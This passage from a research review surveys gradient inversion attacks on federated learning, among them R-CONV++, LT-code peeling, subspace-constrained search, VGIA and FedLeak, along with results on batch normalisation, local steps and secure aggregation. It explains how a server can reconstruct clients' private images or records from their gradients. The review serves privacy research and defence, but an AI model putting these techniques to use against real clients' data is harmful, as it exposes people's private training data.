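|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 41 |
| 64 × 64 | 164 |
| 112 × 112 | 502 |
| 224 × 224 | 2,008 |

A first layer with 64 such filters would give enough weight-gradient equations for an image of at most 40 by 40 pixels. For larger images, R-CONV++ therefore uses these equations only in the last two convolutional layers, where the feature channels are small, and uses equations from the layers' outputs in the first two. This second method must invert the activation function, so it doesn't work with ReLU.

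On small images, R-CONV was both fast and accurate. With LeNet, it reconstructed the test images in about 6 seconds on an ordinary processor, with an average mean squared error of 0.0000002. The 2019 attack took a minute and had an error of 0.093. On the network that Zhu and Blaschko used, R-CONV took 2.5 seconds and R-GAP took 232. R-CONV also performed well on small images when ReLU replaced the other activation functions.

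For larger images, the attack reconstructed ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a LeNet with extra filters. Judging by the printed pictures, the reconstructions were nearly perfect at 64 by 64 pixels and worse at 112 by 112, though still better than R-GAP's.

For batches, R-CONV++ divides the gradients of the last layer, class by class. If only one image in the batch belongs to a class, that image dominates the class's gradient, and the division returns approximately its features. The attack then works back to the pixels. If two images share a class, their features mix. The tests used CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes, so one can calculate how many images in a random batch should have a class to themselves:

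| Batch size | Images recovered | Expected number with their own class |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 24 | 23.4 |
| 48 | 32 | 29.9 |

The recovered numbers are close to the expected ones, which suggests that repeated classes caused most of the failures. If so, the attack should do much worse on a dataset with few classes. The batch version also does not cover ReLU. Smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many newer networks use, are a problem for every version of the attack because the attacker cannot work out their derivative from the output alone.

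### Peeling images out of a batch

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) makes progress on large batches for networks whose first layer is fully connected. The attack starts with neurons that only one image activates. After recovering such an image, the attacker subtracts its contribution from the whole gradient. The gradients of other neurons then depend on only one remaining image, so the attacker can divide again to recover it.

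In the earlier example, one neuron mixed two images and had a weight gradient of (−0.08, 0.26, 0.14) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Suppose another neuron has already revealed the first image. The attacker runs that image through the model, finds that it contributed (0.08, 0.28, 0.20) to the mixed neuron's weight gradient and 0.4 to its bias gradient, and subtracts these contributions. This leaves a weight gradient of (−0.16, −0.02, −0.06) and a bias gradient of −0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives the second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3).

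Subtracting a false image would corrupt every later step, so the attack checks each candidate first. It runs the candidate through the model with every possible label and computes the resulting bias gradients. A genuine image with the right label reproduces the observed values, while a mixture of images doesn't match them with any label. The check also identifies the image's label, even if other images in the batch share it.

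Subtraction also removes a limit on earlier attacks. If one image is the exact average of two others, its pre-ReLU value at any neuron is the average of theirs, so it can't be positive when both of theirs are negative. No neuron can respond to that image alone until the attacker has removed at least one of the others.

These are the average shares of each batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered, from a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer:

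| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The network in these tests had only two layers and was untrained, with random weights, although the abstract describes the target as "an honestly trained network". Training changes which neurons respond to which images, so these percentages may not hold later in training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi don't give the pixel size of their ImageNet photographs, though the division would work the same way at any size.

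The attack can stop early if it runs out of neurons that only one remaining image activates. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive rounds, then stalled with 195 still mixed together. It recovered unusual images first, often ones darker than the rest, because they activated neurons that few others did. If a client's data includes rare cases, the attack may therefore expose them first.

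The tests also covered only clients that send the gradient of a single batch, and they used 64-bit arithmetic. Neural networks usually train at lower precision, where rounding errors might build up with each subtraction. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave clients that take several training steps, and networks that begin with a convolution, to future work.

### Using the mixtures to narrow a search

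The attack in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* still requires a search, but it uses the same division to make the search easier. For each neuron, this division gives a different mixture of the images in the batch. With enough neurons, the attacker can find the set of all possible mixtures, which includes the private images.

An ordinary search for 16 CIFAR-10 images has to find 49,152 pixel values. Restricting each image to the mixtures reduces this to 15 numbers per image, or 240 for the batch. The strict version of the attack searches only these numbers, while a softer version searches the pixels and penalises images that deviate from the mixtures. Both versions keep the cosine similarity and smoothness penalty of Geiping and colleagues' attack, and both apply the same idea to the inputs of later fully connected layers.

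The attack assumes an honest-but-curious server, and its main target was a trained network with three fully connected layers. With leaky ReLU and batches of 128, the soft version had an LPIPS of 0.092 on 64-by-64-pixel Tiny-ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.406 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. The soft version did worse on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, with an LPIPS of 0.481 at the same batch size. These results show that an attack can still work when the height and width double, if every pixel has its own weights. They don't prove that larger images are easier to recover, because the datasets also differ in content and number of classes.

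With ordinary ReLU, results on Tiny-ImageNet were much worse. For batches of 32, the soft version's LPIPS rose from 0.062 to 0.366. At most ten neurons were active in the second layer, too few to determine that layer's set of mixtures.

An attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size. Overestimating it often helped, because the search tends to find some images twice and miss others, and extra places in the batch give it more chances to find them all. For 16 CIFAR-10 images on a ReLU network, assuming a batch of 32 improved the soft version's LPIPS from 0.161 to 0.034. This score counts only the best 16 reconstructions, so the attacker would have to pick them out from the duplicates.

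### Certifying each reconstruction

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an attacker can know that a reconstruction is right. This matters most for tables of numbers, where a false record looks as plausible as a real one. The paper's attack, VGIA, needs an active server and a network whose first layer is fully connected.

The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so the neurons switch on at different thresholds along a single direction. Neighbouring thresholds cut the data into slices. A neuron with a slightly lower threshold responds to every image its neighbour does, plus those in the slice between them. The server sets up the later layers so that, after rescaling, subtracting one neuron's weight gradient from the other's cancels the shared contributions and leaves only the slice's. If the slice contains one image,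 dividing this difference by the matching difference in bias gradients recovers that image.

The server checks that a slice holds only one image by cutting it more finely in the next round and changing the last layer's weights. The new weights change the images' error signals, so two images that still share a slice mix in different proportions than before. If the server can build the old mixture from the new slices, each new slice almost certainly contains at most one image.

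On a client with 2,048 census records, VGIA recovered every record in 11 rounds and verified them all by the twelfth. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers took 20 rounds. After four rounds, about 30% of its reconstructions were false, and the attacker couldn't tell which ones. VGIA also recovered a client's 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images in about 12 rounds.

In these tests, the client sent one gradient for its entire dataset in each round. Diana and colleagues also tested clients that take several training steps before reporting. The attack then recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 census records, depending on the number of steps and the batch size, and misclassified some false records as genuine. A client could easily detect the attack because all the neurons in a layer have identical weights, but Diana and colleagues assume that clients don't check.

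### Do the results extend to ordinary convolutional networks?

The peeling attack, the subspace search and VGIA don't extend to ordinary convolutional networks so far. All three reconstructed images only from networks that begin with a fully connected layer:

| Attack | Server | First layer | Largest images | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GAP | Honest-but-curious | Convolutional | 32 × 32 | 1 |
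| R-CONV++ | Honest-but-curious | Convolutional | 112 × 112 | 1 (up to 48 at 32 × 32) |
| Peeling | Honest-but-curious or active | Fully connected | ImageNet, size not given | Mostly recovered up to 128 without tampering |
| Subspace search | Honest-but-curious | Fully connected | 64 × 64 | 16 to 256 |
| VGIA | Active | Fully connected | 32 × 32 | The client's whole dataset |

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that the fully connected layers in standard networks such as ResNet and VGG come near the end. The division still works there, but it returns the features that enter the layer, not the pixels. In VGG-16, a 224 by 224 colour image has been reduced to 25,088 features by that point, a sixth of the number of pixel values, and ReLU has set many of them to zero. In ResNet-18, only 512 numbers are left, each the average of a feature channel. Many different images could produce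 the same 512 averages, so an attacker would need the gradients of earlier layers or a prior to find the right one.

Even the features are hard to separate in a batch. On a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the subspace attack was tested only for recovering features. For batches of 256, the strict version of the search reached a cosine similarity with the true features of 0.957 when the attacker knew the labels and 0.614 when the attacker didn't (1 is a perfect match). Turning the features into an image would take another search.

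R-CONV++ deals with convolutional layers, but its larger reconstructions come from a small network without ReLU. ResNet-18 has both ReLU and pooling, and according to the paper, pooling discards information the attack needs.

### Active servers and detection

An active server can get round the convolutional layers by changing the model. Some attacks insert a fully connected layer in front of the network, and others set the convolutional filters so that they pass the image through unchanged. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the architecture and alters only the weights and biases. It uses a fully connected layer already in the network to separate the images' features, then searches for the simplest image that fits each set. Wang and Li argue that such attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. If a server inserts a layer, for example, standard software either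 reports an error or ignores the layer when the client loads the weights. Filters that pass the image through unchanged are also easy to spot, because one weight is much larger than the rest. Subtler attacks train the malicious weights instead of setting them by hand, but Wang and Li find that these depend on batch normalisation and on clients that take only one training step. Carletti and colleagues examined four recent attacks that were supposed to be stealthy, not including ARES, and report that clients can detect them if they check for improbable patterns in the weights or unusual changes in the loss and gradients.

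## When an attack fails, is the optimiser at fault or the gradient?

The optimiser, the gradient or the shape of the objective can be at fault. In the most direct tests, Valadi and colleagues found that on some networks the attacker's objective hardly indicates where the private image lies, so a better optimiser would not help. On others, the objective falls towards the image but the attack still fails. They conclude that the gradients of modern vision networks contain too little information to reconstruct an image. Their experiments are good evidence that current attacks fail on these networks, but weaker evidence that the information is missing, because in several other experiments a different search recovered more from the same gradient.

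### A walk from noise to the private image

Valadi and colleagues designed a probe that tests the objective without running an optimiser. It requires the private image, so it is useful to researchers but not to attackers.

1. Draw a noise image x₀ and follow the straight line from it to the private image x\*. Each point on the line is (1 − α)x₀ + αx\*, so α = 0 is the noise and α = 1 is the private image.
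2. Compute the attack's own objective at 141 points, from α = −0.2 to α = 1.2.
3. At every fifth point, compare a step towards the private image with ten steps of the same length in random directions.
4. Repeat this from ten different noise images.

The non-specificity rate, ν, is the share of tests in which the step towards the private image does not lower the objective more than the random steps do. A rate near 0 means the step towards the private image lowers the objective more than random steps almost everywhere on the line, while a rate near 1 means it is no better than a random step.

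The comparison is necessary because an objective can decrease along the path to the private image even when minimising it would take the search elsewhere. In the earlier two-pixel example, the private image was (0.9, 0.1) and the gradient revealed only that the pixels add up to 1. Suppose the objective is the squared error of that sum and the search is at (0.2, 0.2), where the objective is 0.36. A step of length 0.1 towards the private image lowers it to 0.27, but a step of the same length that brightens both pixels equally lowers it further, to 0.21.

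The random directions are smooth because Valadi and colleagues draw noise at a quarter of the image's resolution and enlarge it. This probably makes the test fairer, because the objective penalises rough images, so a step of pixel-by-pixel noise would be too easy to beat. They use the same directions for every network.

These are some of the rates they found:

| Network | Normalisation | ν |
|---|---|---|
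| YOLOv8-nano | Training mode | 0.97 |
| YOLOv8-nano | Inference mode | 0.00 |
| DETR | Fixed statistics in both modes | 0.91 |
| ConvNeXt-T | No batch normalisation | 0.01 |

YOLOv8-nano and DETR are object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph. The attacker receives the correct bounding box for every object, just as attackers of classifiers usually receive the image's label.

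For YOLOv8-nano, switching batch normalisation from fixed to current statistics raised the rate from 0.00 to 0.97. No optimiser that follows the slope can do well when the slope is so weakly related to the private image. But batch statistics can't be the only cause of such high rates, because DETR also has a high rate and doesn't use them.

A high rate still doesn't prove that the gradient lacks the information, because the probe detects a badly shaped objective, and missing information is only one possible cause. In the earlier example with one ReLU unit, the private input was 3 and the client sent a weight gradient of 3 and a bias gradient of 1. The objective is flat for any guess below 1, so the probe would find no direction better than another there. Yet dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the private input exactly.

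A low rate doesn't mean that the attack will work, either. The attack on ConvNeXt-T fails despite a rate of 0.01. One reason may be that the attacker doesn't know the straight line to the private image, and the optimiser follows the steepest slope at each point, which may lead elsewhere. Beating ten random directions is also a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions, where most directions have little effect on anything the objective measures. This may be why, at 224 by 224 pixels, the probe doesn't distinguish networks that leak from those that don't.

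### False failures from rounding

Rounding can make an attack or a probe seem to fail even when the objective is fine. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. The largest number below 1 that it can represent is about 0.99999994.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the gradients come to match. Two gradients at an angle of 0.0002 radians have a cosine distance of 0.00000002. In single precision, their similarity rounds to exactly 1 and the distance to 0, so the objective looks flat although the gradients differ. Two small steps can therefore appear equally good, or rounding errors can determine which one appears better.

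Valadi and colleagues found that single precision caused false failures of this kind, and they compute the cosine term of the probe in double precision, which stores about 16 digits. Other reported attacks that stalled at a small cosine distance may have reached the limit of their arithmetic precision. Switching to double precision takes little work compared with developing a new attack because, if the gradients are accurate enough, only their comparison needs the extra digits.

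### Starting the search next to the answer

A second experiment tests whether the search moves towards the private image when it starts close to it. Valadi and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the private image, a CIFAR-10 photograph, and started the attack from each noisy copy, which no real attacker would have. They used networks designed for ImageNet but adapted to images of 32 by 32 pixels.

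An attack can fail in two ways. If the objective doesn't guide the search towards the private image, the search won't improve even a good starting image. If many images fit the gradient about equally well, the search improves its objective but may end at a different image.

The results depended on the network:

- On Swin-T, a transformer that compares patches only within small windows, the attack recovered the photograph accurately from every starting image.
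- On ConvNeXt-T, it recovered recognisable content only when the starting image already contained much of it. In practice, about 40% of the pixels had to be correct.
- ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and MaxViT-T, which combines convolution with attention, needed equally good starting images. On these two networks, the search sometimes made the image worse while its loss went down.

Swin-T is a useful control because it shows that the attack works. The last result supports the idea that many images fit the gradient, but the loss fell only relative to the starting image. The private image has a gradient distance of zero, so to show that another image fits equally well, the search would have to bring its distance close to zero too. The smoothness penalty may also move the search away from the photograph, even if only one image has the right gradient. A photograph is rarely the smoothest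 image available, so a blurred copy may score lower on the complete objective.

The smoothness penalty could also explain some of the successes. Valadi and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement over the noisier starting images came from smoothing away the noise, which requires no information from the gradient. A run with the penalty and no gradient would show how much of the improvement comes from smoothing alone.

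In *APRIL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a cleaner example of many images fitting one gradient. They attacked vision transformers with and without the gradient of the positional embeddings. Without it, the search found images that looked nothing like the original but had almost exactly the same gradient.

Lu and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether the false images appeared because there were fewer equations. Leaving out the positional embeddings reduced the number of gradient entries from 7,123,210 to 7,116,682, or by less than 0.1%. When they restored these entries and left out a whole transformer layer instead, only 6,533,002 entries remained, but the false images did not appear. The few thousand positional entries therefore constrained the image more than the roughly 590,000 entries from that layer did.

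The jumbled patches that Badiya and colleagues found in LoRA fine-tuning reflect the same ambiguity. In both cases the search found an image that matched the gradient, but the gradient wasn't enough to determine the original.

### One photograph at 224 by 224 pixels

Valadi and colleagues also attacked networks in their standard form, using an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The batch held only that image, and the attacker knew its label. They ran the attack 30 times on each network from different random starts, while an automatic search tuned the learning rate and the weights of the penalties.

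Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and the recovery was partial. With a batch of two, it disappeared. This summary combines the results at both sizes:

| Network | 224 × 224, standard network | 32 × 32, adapted network |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Partial, for a single image | Recovered |
| SwinV2-T | Failed | Recovered |
| ViT-B/16 | Failed | Failed |
| MaxViT-T | Failed | Failed |
| ConvNeXt-T | Failed | Failed |

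A shortage of equations can't explain the loss at batch size two. Swin-T has about 28 million weights, so its gradient gives more than 90 equations for each of the 301,056 pixel values in two photographs, though many of those equations may be redundant, as with the ResNets discussed earlier.

Valadi and colleagues chose the attack's settings by comparing its reconstructions with the original photograph, which no attacker could do. A bad learning rate or an unlucky start is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. They also report that successful attacks, such as those on Swin-T, produce recognisable structure within the first few steps, so longer runs would probably not have changed the outcome.

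The choice of photograph is a weakness because it favours Swin-T in the comparison. They drew five candidates at random, picked the one the attack reconstructed best on Swin-T, and used it for all the networks. One of the other four might have leaked more from ConvNeXt-T or ViT-B/16. With a single target, we also can't tell how much the result varies between images. Geiping and colleagues' results on trained ResNets varied widely between photographs.

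### Training mode and inference mode

The effect of batch normalisation on YOLOv8-nano has a mathematical basis, which Valadi and colleagues set out in an earlier version of their paper, titled *From Research to Reality*. Let σ be the standard deviation by which a batch normalisation layer divides. Call a normalised value x̂ᵢ, and the derivative of the loss with respect to it dᵢ. In inference mode, the error signal that passes back through the layer is

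dᵢ / σ

In training mode it is

(dᵢ − mean(d) − x̂ᵢ · mean(d · x̂)) / σ

The means are over every position of the feature channel and every image in the batch. In inference mode, σ is a constant, so each error signal passes through independently of the others. In training mode, changing one pixel changes the mean and σ, and therefore the error signals everywhere else. The attacker's objective contains products of all these quantities.

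Valadi and colleagues made many attempts in which the attacker knew the client's exact mean and standard deviation and used the same backward computation as the client, but none recovered a meaningful image.

Training mode also removes some information permanently. Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the values 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do 2 and 6, which have twice the contrast. In a network such as ResNet-18, where batch normalisation directly follows the first convolution, a photograph and a copy with twice the contrast therefore produce the same loss whatever the weights are (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the layer adds to avoid dividing by zero). This means their gradients are also the same, so no optimiser can recover the contrast. But contrast is only one unknown number out of thousands, and a picture with the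 wrong contrast is still recognisable, so this can't be the main reason attacks fail.

The position of the normalisation layers makes a large difference to whether attacks succeed. In a pre-activation ResNet, normalisation comes before each block's convolutions instead of after them. In training mode, attacks succeeded on a slightly widened ResNet-18 of this type but failed on the ordinary version, so training mode alone is not a reliable protection. In inference mode, the ordinary version leaked too.

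Clients can also give their batch statistics away. During training, the layer updates its stored mean by a fixed rule, in PyTorch normally

new mean = 0.9 · old mean + 0.1 · batch mean

A server that sees the stored value before and after an update can solve for the batch's value. If the stored mean goes from 0.20 to 0.23, the batch mean was (0.23 − 0.18) / 0.1 = 0.5. When clients of the pre-activation network shared these updates, Valadi and colleagues' attack produced nearly perfect images. When clients kept them private, the attacker tried statistics from other batches of similar images and still partly recovered several pictures. However, the attacker chose the best substitute by comparing the results with the originals, so a real attacker would do worse.

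These differences make older results harder to compare. Valadi and colleagues suspect that even the 2019 attack's ResNet experiments used inference mode. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, in an attack on medical scans separate from GradViT, reported good reconstructions of MRI images in training mode. But Valadi and colleagues found that the attack's public code computes the distance between the gradients without differentiating it, so the distance never influences the image. They think the reconstructions came mainly from the penalty on batch statistics, which may be enough when all the images look very similar.

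### Stems that fit the image size

Researchers often test attacks on large networks with small images because the attacks run faster. This can make a network look more vulnerable than it is in normal use. ConvNeXt-T's standard stem, for example, would reduce a CIFAR-10 image to 8 by 8 positions, so people who use such networks on small images usually change the stem to preserve more positions.

Valadi and colleagues observed that stems designed for the size of the images tend to suppress leakage, while mismatched or simplified stems can make the image easier to recover. The results for SwinV2-T are consistent with this, since it leaked at 32 by 32 pixels after adaptation but not at 224 by 224 in its standard form. However, the image size changed along with the stem, so this comparison doesn't isolate the stem's effect.

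The stem can't be the whole explanation, since Swin-T leaked and ConvNeXt-T did not, even though their stems are almost the same. Both turn each 4 by 4 block of colour pixels, which has 48 values, into 96 features, so neither creates a shortage of output values by Zhu and Blaschko's counting rule. Valadi and colleagues say that no single design choice determines whether a network is vulnerable, and they present their observations about stems and normalisation as patterns rather than proven causes.

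The same caution applies to their experiment on YOLOv8-nano's structure. In the earlier version of the paper, attacks on the unmodified detector failed even in inference mode. When the researchers replaced about half of its complex modules with simple ResNet blocks, the right colours appeared, and when they replaced all of them, parts of the scene became recognisable. The replacement both made the network shallower and added skip connections, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

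### Measuring how smoothly the gradient changes

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, explain failures by the shape of the objective. They argue that the attack is easier when the gradient changes smoothly as the image changes, because a rough objective has more local minima. Their measure, IGSA (input-gradient smoothness analysis), is

IGSA(x) = 1 / average of ‖J(xₖ) · ω‖

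*J* is the matrix from the first section, which describes how each gradient entry changes with each pixel. The average is over 10,000 images xₖ within 0.001 of the private image. The weights ω are larger for shallow layers than for deep ones, by up to a factor of two. A high value means small changes to the image hardly change the gradient.

Du and colleagues followed nine networks through 100 rounds of federated training on CIFAR-10, attacking each as it trained with the method of Geiping and colleagues. At first IGSA was high and the attack worked. As the networks learned, IGSA fell and began to fluctuate, and the reconstructions got worse. For VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. Geiping and colleagues recovered photographs from fully trained networks, so Du and colleagues' conclusion that the attack works only early in training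 is too strong as a general rule. But a decline during training fits the drop seen with L-BFGS on a trained LeNet.

It is unclear whether IGSA explains the decline. A gradient that doesn't change with the image would get the best possible score, although it contains no information about the image. This happens with the single ReLU unit when the private input is below 1, because every such input produces the same gradient of two zeros, so *J* is zero and IGSA is infinite. The measure also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 divides IGSA by 10, but doesn't affect an attack that compares only the directions of gradients. Du and colleagues rescale the values separately for each network, so their curves show changes during training but can't be used to rank networks.

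IGSA also covers only the immediate surroundings of the private image, whereas the probe covers the whole line from noise to the image. Most searches fail long before they get close to the image. Nobody seems to have run IGSA and the probe on the same networks, which would show whether ν rises during training as IGSA falls.

### The 64 by 64 limit again

Du and colleagues also tested four attacks on an untrained ResNet-18, using images from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels. They report that the attacks work well only below 64 by 64 pixels and with batches of fewer than 30 images. This resembles the 2019 limit, although these attacks used Adam.

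The resemblance may be accidental, because the attacks began to fail at the size where the dataset changed. The images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels came from CIFAR-10, and those of 128 by 128 and above came from ImageNet. The 64 by 64 images were enlarged from 32 by 32, so they contained no extra detail. The pixel searches also stopped after 8,000 steps at every size, a third of the number that Geiping and colleagues allowed.

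Du and colleagues explain the limit with a theorem that if the gradient has fewer entries than the batch has pixel values, some other batch has the same gradient. This is right for typical images and smooth networks, but it doesn't apply to their experiments, because a ResNet-18 has about 15 times as many weights as a 512 by 512 colour image has pixel values. They acknowledge that the practical limit is far below the theoretical one, and they attribute the gap to the sparsity of the network and to the attacker's limited computing power, which is a limit of the search.

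### Does the gradient really lack the information?

Valadi and colleagues describe their negative results as "empirical proofs of infeasibility" for the standard networks they tested. They report that the failures were the same in every run, whatever the starting point and settings, and argue that a weak optimiser would have failed less consistently. They add that the basic objective has hardly changed in seven years and that attackers have made progress mostly by assuming easier conditions.

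An attack can fail consistently because the gradient lacks the necessary information or because the objective is badly shaped. All 30 runs on a network used the same kind of objective, so its faults affect all of them. On Zhu and Blaschko's leaky ReLU network, for example, gradient matching did poorly, but an algebraic method recovered the image almost exactly from the same gradient.

Du and colleagues' paper contains another, which they present as a finding about network design. GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 are built from modules that apply filters of several sizes side by side. When the attacker matched only the gradient of a single module, the reconstructions were much better than with the full gradient:

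| Network | Gradient used | Share of the weights | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Full | 100% | 0.205 |
| GoogLeNet | First module only | 2.27% | 0.088 |
| Inception-v3 | Full | 100% | 0.267 |
| Inception-v3 | First module only | 1.14% | 0.086 |

The full gradient includes the module's gradient, so it contains at least as much information, but matching all of it was a harder search. A researcher who had tried only the full gradient would have seen the attack fail on Inception-v3 and might have concluded that the gradient lacked the information.

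*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* and the layer-by-layer attack by Ye and colleagues also improved results by searching better with the same gradient, so progress has not depended only on easier conditions.

The evidence on vision transformers conflicts. Valadi and colleagues recovered nothing recognisable from ViT-B/16, whereas GradViT succeeded with ImageNet photographs on the same type of network. GradViT relied on a learned prior, and Valadi and colleagues left such priors out of their tests. They argue, correctly, that priors stabilise the search without adding information about the private image, but a prior can make information in the gradient usable. For example, Hatamizadeh and colleagues could not have determined whose faces were in a batch from the prior alone.

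For transformers with a particular layout, Lu and colleagues proved that the information is there. If the positional embeddings feed directly into the first attention layer, their gradient equals the error signal *E* at that layer's input *z*. The input then satisfies a linear equation whose other terms the server already has:

E zᵀ = Qᵀ(∂ℓ/∂Q) + Kᵀ(∂ℓ/∂K) + Vᵀ(∂ℓ/∂V)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the layer's three weight matrices. Solving for *z* and undoing the patch embedding gives a nearly perfect copy of a single image, without a search. The equation no longer holds in the standard ViT, which has a normalisation layer and a skip connection in between. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports that this algebraic attack also reconstructs ImageNet photographs from ordinary ViTs, which would contradict Valadi and colleagues' conclusion unless those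 networks had a layout for which the equation holds.

On the standard ViT, Lu and colleagues had to search for the image with an optimiser, and their ImageNet reconstructions scored poorly on the usual metrics, with an average SSIM of 0.10. So there is no proof either way about whether the gradient of a standard ViT determines a large photograph.

A more direct test would start at the private image and look for visible changes that leave the gradient almost the same. If there were many, the gradient would lack the information needed to tell these images apart, or the differences would be too small to survive rounding. If there were none, the gradient would at least distinguish the private image from nearby ones, and the search would more likely be at fault. The probe and the damaged starting images test this less directly, because both depend on how the objective behaves on the way to the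 image.

Valadi and colleagues tested large networks for everyday photographs, so their conclusion doesn't cover the much smaller networks that medical projects may train. The U-Net on which both L-BFGS and Adam failed to recover MRI slices is a separate case. Its developers have the private slices, so they could run the probe on it to find out whether minimising the objective leads towards those slices.

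## How far does the threat reach in working federated systems?

The threat from an honest-but-curious server is greatest when a client computes its update from a few images in a single training step. Larger batches, several local steps and secure aggregation make inversion harder. One of the strongest recent attacks fails once the server receives only the sum of three clients' updates. High resolution alone is a poor defence, because clients usually shrink their images before training and some leaks don't require a reconstructed image.

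### Batches, local steps and sums

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how people train federated models in practice in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. Batches typically hold 16 to 64 images, and clients most often report after either one training step or one epoch (a full pass through their data). Many of the attacks described so far assume a single step on a single image.

A larger batch adds unknowns without adding gradient entries. A batch of 64 colour images at 224 by 224 pixels has about 9.6 million pixel values. ResNet-10, a small classifier that Fan and colleagues attacked, has about 4.9 million weights, each with one gradient entry. At that batch size, even a perfect optimiser couldn't determine every pixel without a prior.

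Several local steps cause a different problem. If a client takes *K* steps of size η, starting from weights *w*₀, it ends with

w_K = w₀ − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

The server can work out the sum of the gradients from the change in the weights. But the client computed each gradient with different weights and usually on a different batch, and the server doesn't receive the intermediate weights. The simplest attack treats the sum as if the client had computed every gradient at *w*₀.

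The one-weight model from the first section shows the size of the error. Its gradient is *wx*², the weight starts at 1 and the private input is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the client's first gradient is 4, which lowers the weight to 0.6, and the second is 2.4. The average is 3.2. An attacker who treats this average as the gradient at the starting weight computes an input of √3.2, or about 1.79. With a step size of 0.001, the weight barely changes and the attacker gets 1.998. An attacker can also simulate both steps and search for an input that produces the same final weight. With the larger step size, that search can find the correct input of 2, but the second step introduces a new ambiguity because an input of 4 gives the same final weight.

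Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. For every entry of the update, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to send 4, 7 and 1. After masking, they send 29, −5 and −12, which reveal nothing individually but still add up to 12. The server can train the model as before, because it needs only the sum.

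With secure aggregation, the attacker sees only the sum of the clients' updates, which in effect merges their batches into one. The sum is still exact, so secure aggregation offers less protection against attacks that can handle large batches, such as the peeling attack on networks with a fully connected first layer. Protection also depends on the number of clients, because in a federation of two, either client can subtract its own update from the sum and obtain the other's.

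Estimates of the overhead vary widely. Fan and colleagues give about 702 seconds per client and 794 seconds for the server in each round, although a client's training took 2.6 seconds. Raggio and colleagues used a newer protocol with four hospitals and observed no measurable overhead, but they warn that overhead grows with the number of participants.

### The case that researchers exaggerated the risk

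Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) that earlier work had probably exaggerated the danger. They simulated nine clients that trained a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight of them held between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth held one image and took one step per round, which made it the "high-risk" client.

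The clients ran batch normalisation in training mode and sent its updated running averages to the server. The attack used these averages as a target for the dummy images. It started from an average chest X-ray computed from another public dataset, rather than from noise.

Because chest X-rays look so alike, Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured how much closer to the original the attack came than its own starting image:

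RDLV = (SSIM of reconstruction − SSIM of starting image) / SSIM of starting image

In one example, the starting image already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the private X-ray. A reconstruction that scored 0.55 would have a relative data leakage value (RDLV) of about 0.49, while one that scored 0.37 would have revealed nothing by this measure.

Only the high-risk client had a clearly positive value. Even the client that took a single step on eight images did not. Later in training, the attack produced more realistic X-rays from the other clients' updates, but these did not match any image in the training set. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that clients with more images, larger batches and more local steps are not at high risk of leaking identifiable images.

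The experiment's training set-up is realistic, but the attack may have been weak. Valadi and colleagues found that the public code for what seems to be the same attack in effect ignores the gradient distance. This would fit another of the paper's findings, that the attack fails when clients keep their batch statistics private. If the experiments used that code, the results for larger clients show that batch statistics reveal little about individual images, but are weak evidence about what gradients reveal.

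### An attack designed for realistic training

Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and blame the failure of earlier attacks on poor searches. On small images, an older attack stopped when its gradient was still at a distance of about 0.15 to 0.2 from the client's. Yet when they changed every pixel value of the private image by 16/255, a visible amount of noise, the distance stayed below 0.1. The search had therefore missed much better gradient matches near the private image.

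They also argue that the private image is probably the only one that produces its gradient, because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. On MNIST, for example, ResNet-10 has about 48 times as many weights as a batch of 128 digits has pixels. For large batches of colour photographs, the pixels outnumber the weights, as the count above shows. Their uniqueness theorem covers networks that begin with fully connected layers, and they extend it only loosely to convolutional ones.

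Their attack, FedLeak, needs only an honest-but-curious server and doesn't use batch statistics or images similar to the client's. It makes two main changes to gradient matching:

- It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest magnitudes.
- At each step, it computes the slope of the objective at the current image and at a second image a short distance away, then blends the two, giving the second a weight of 0.7. Where the slopes point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, which shortens the step.

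FedLeak's objective combines the sum of absolute differences between gradient entries with cosine distance, total variation and a penalty on active neurons. Minimising it with Adam for 10,000 steps takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

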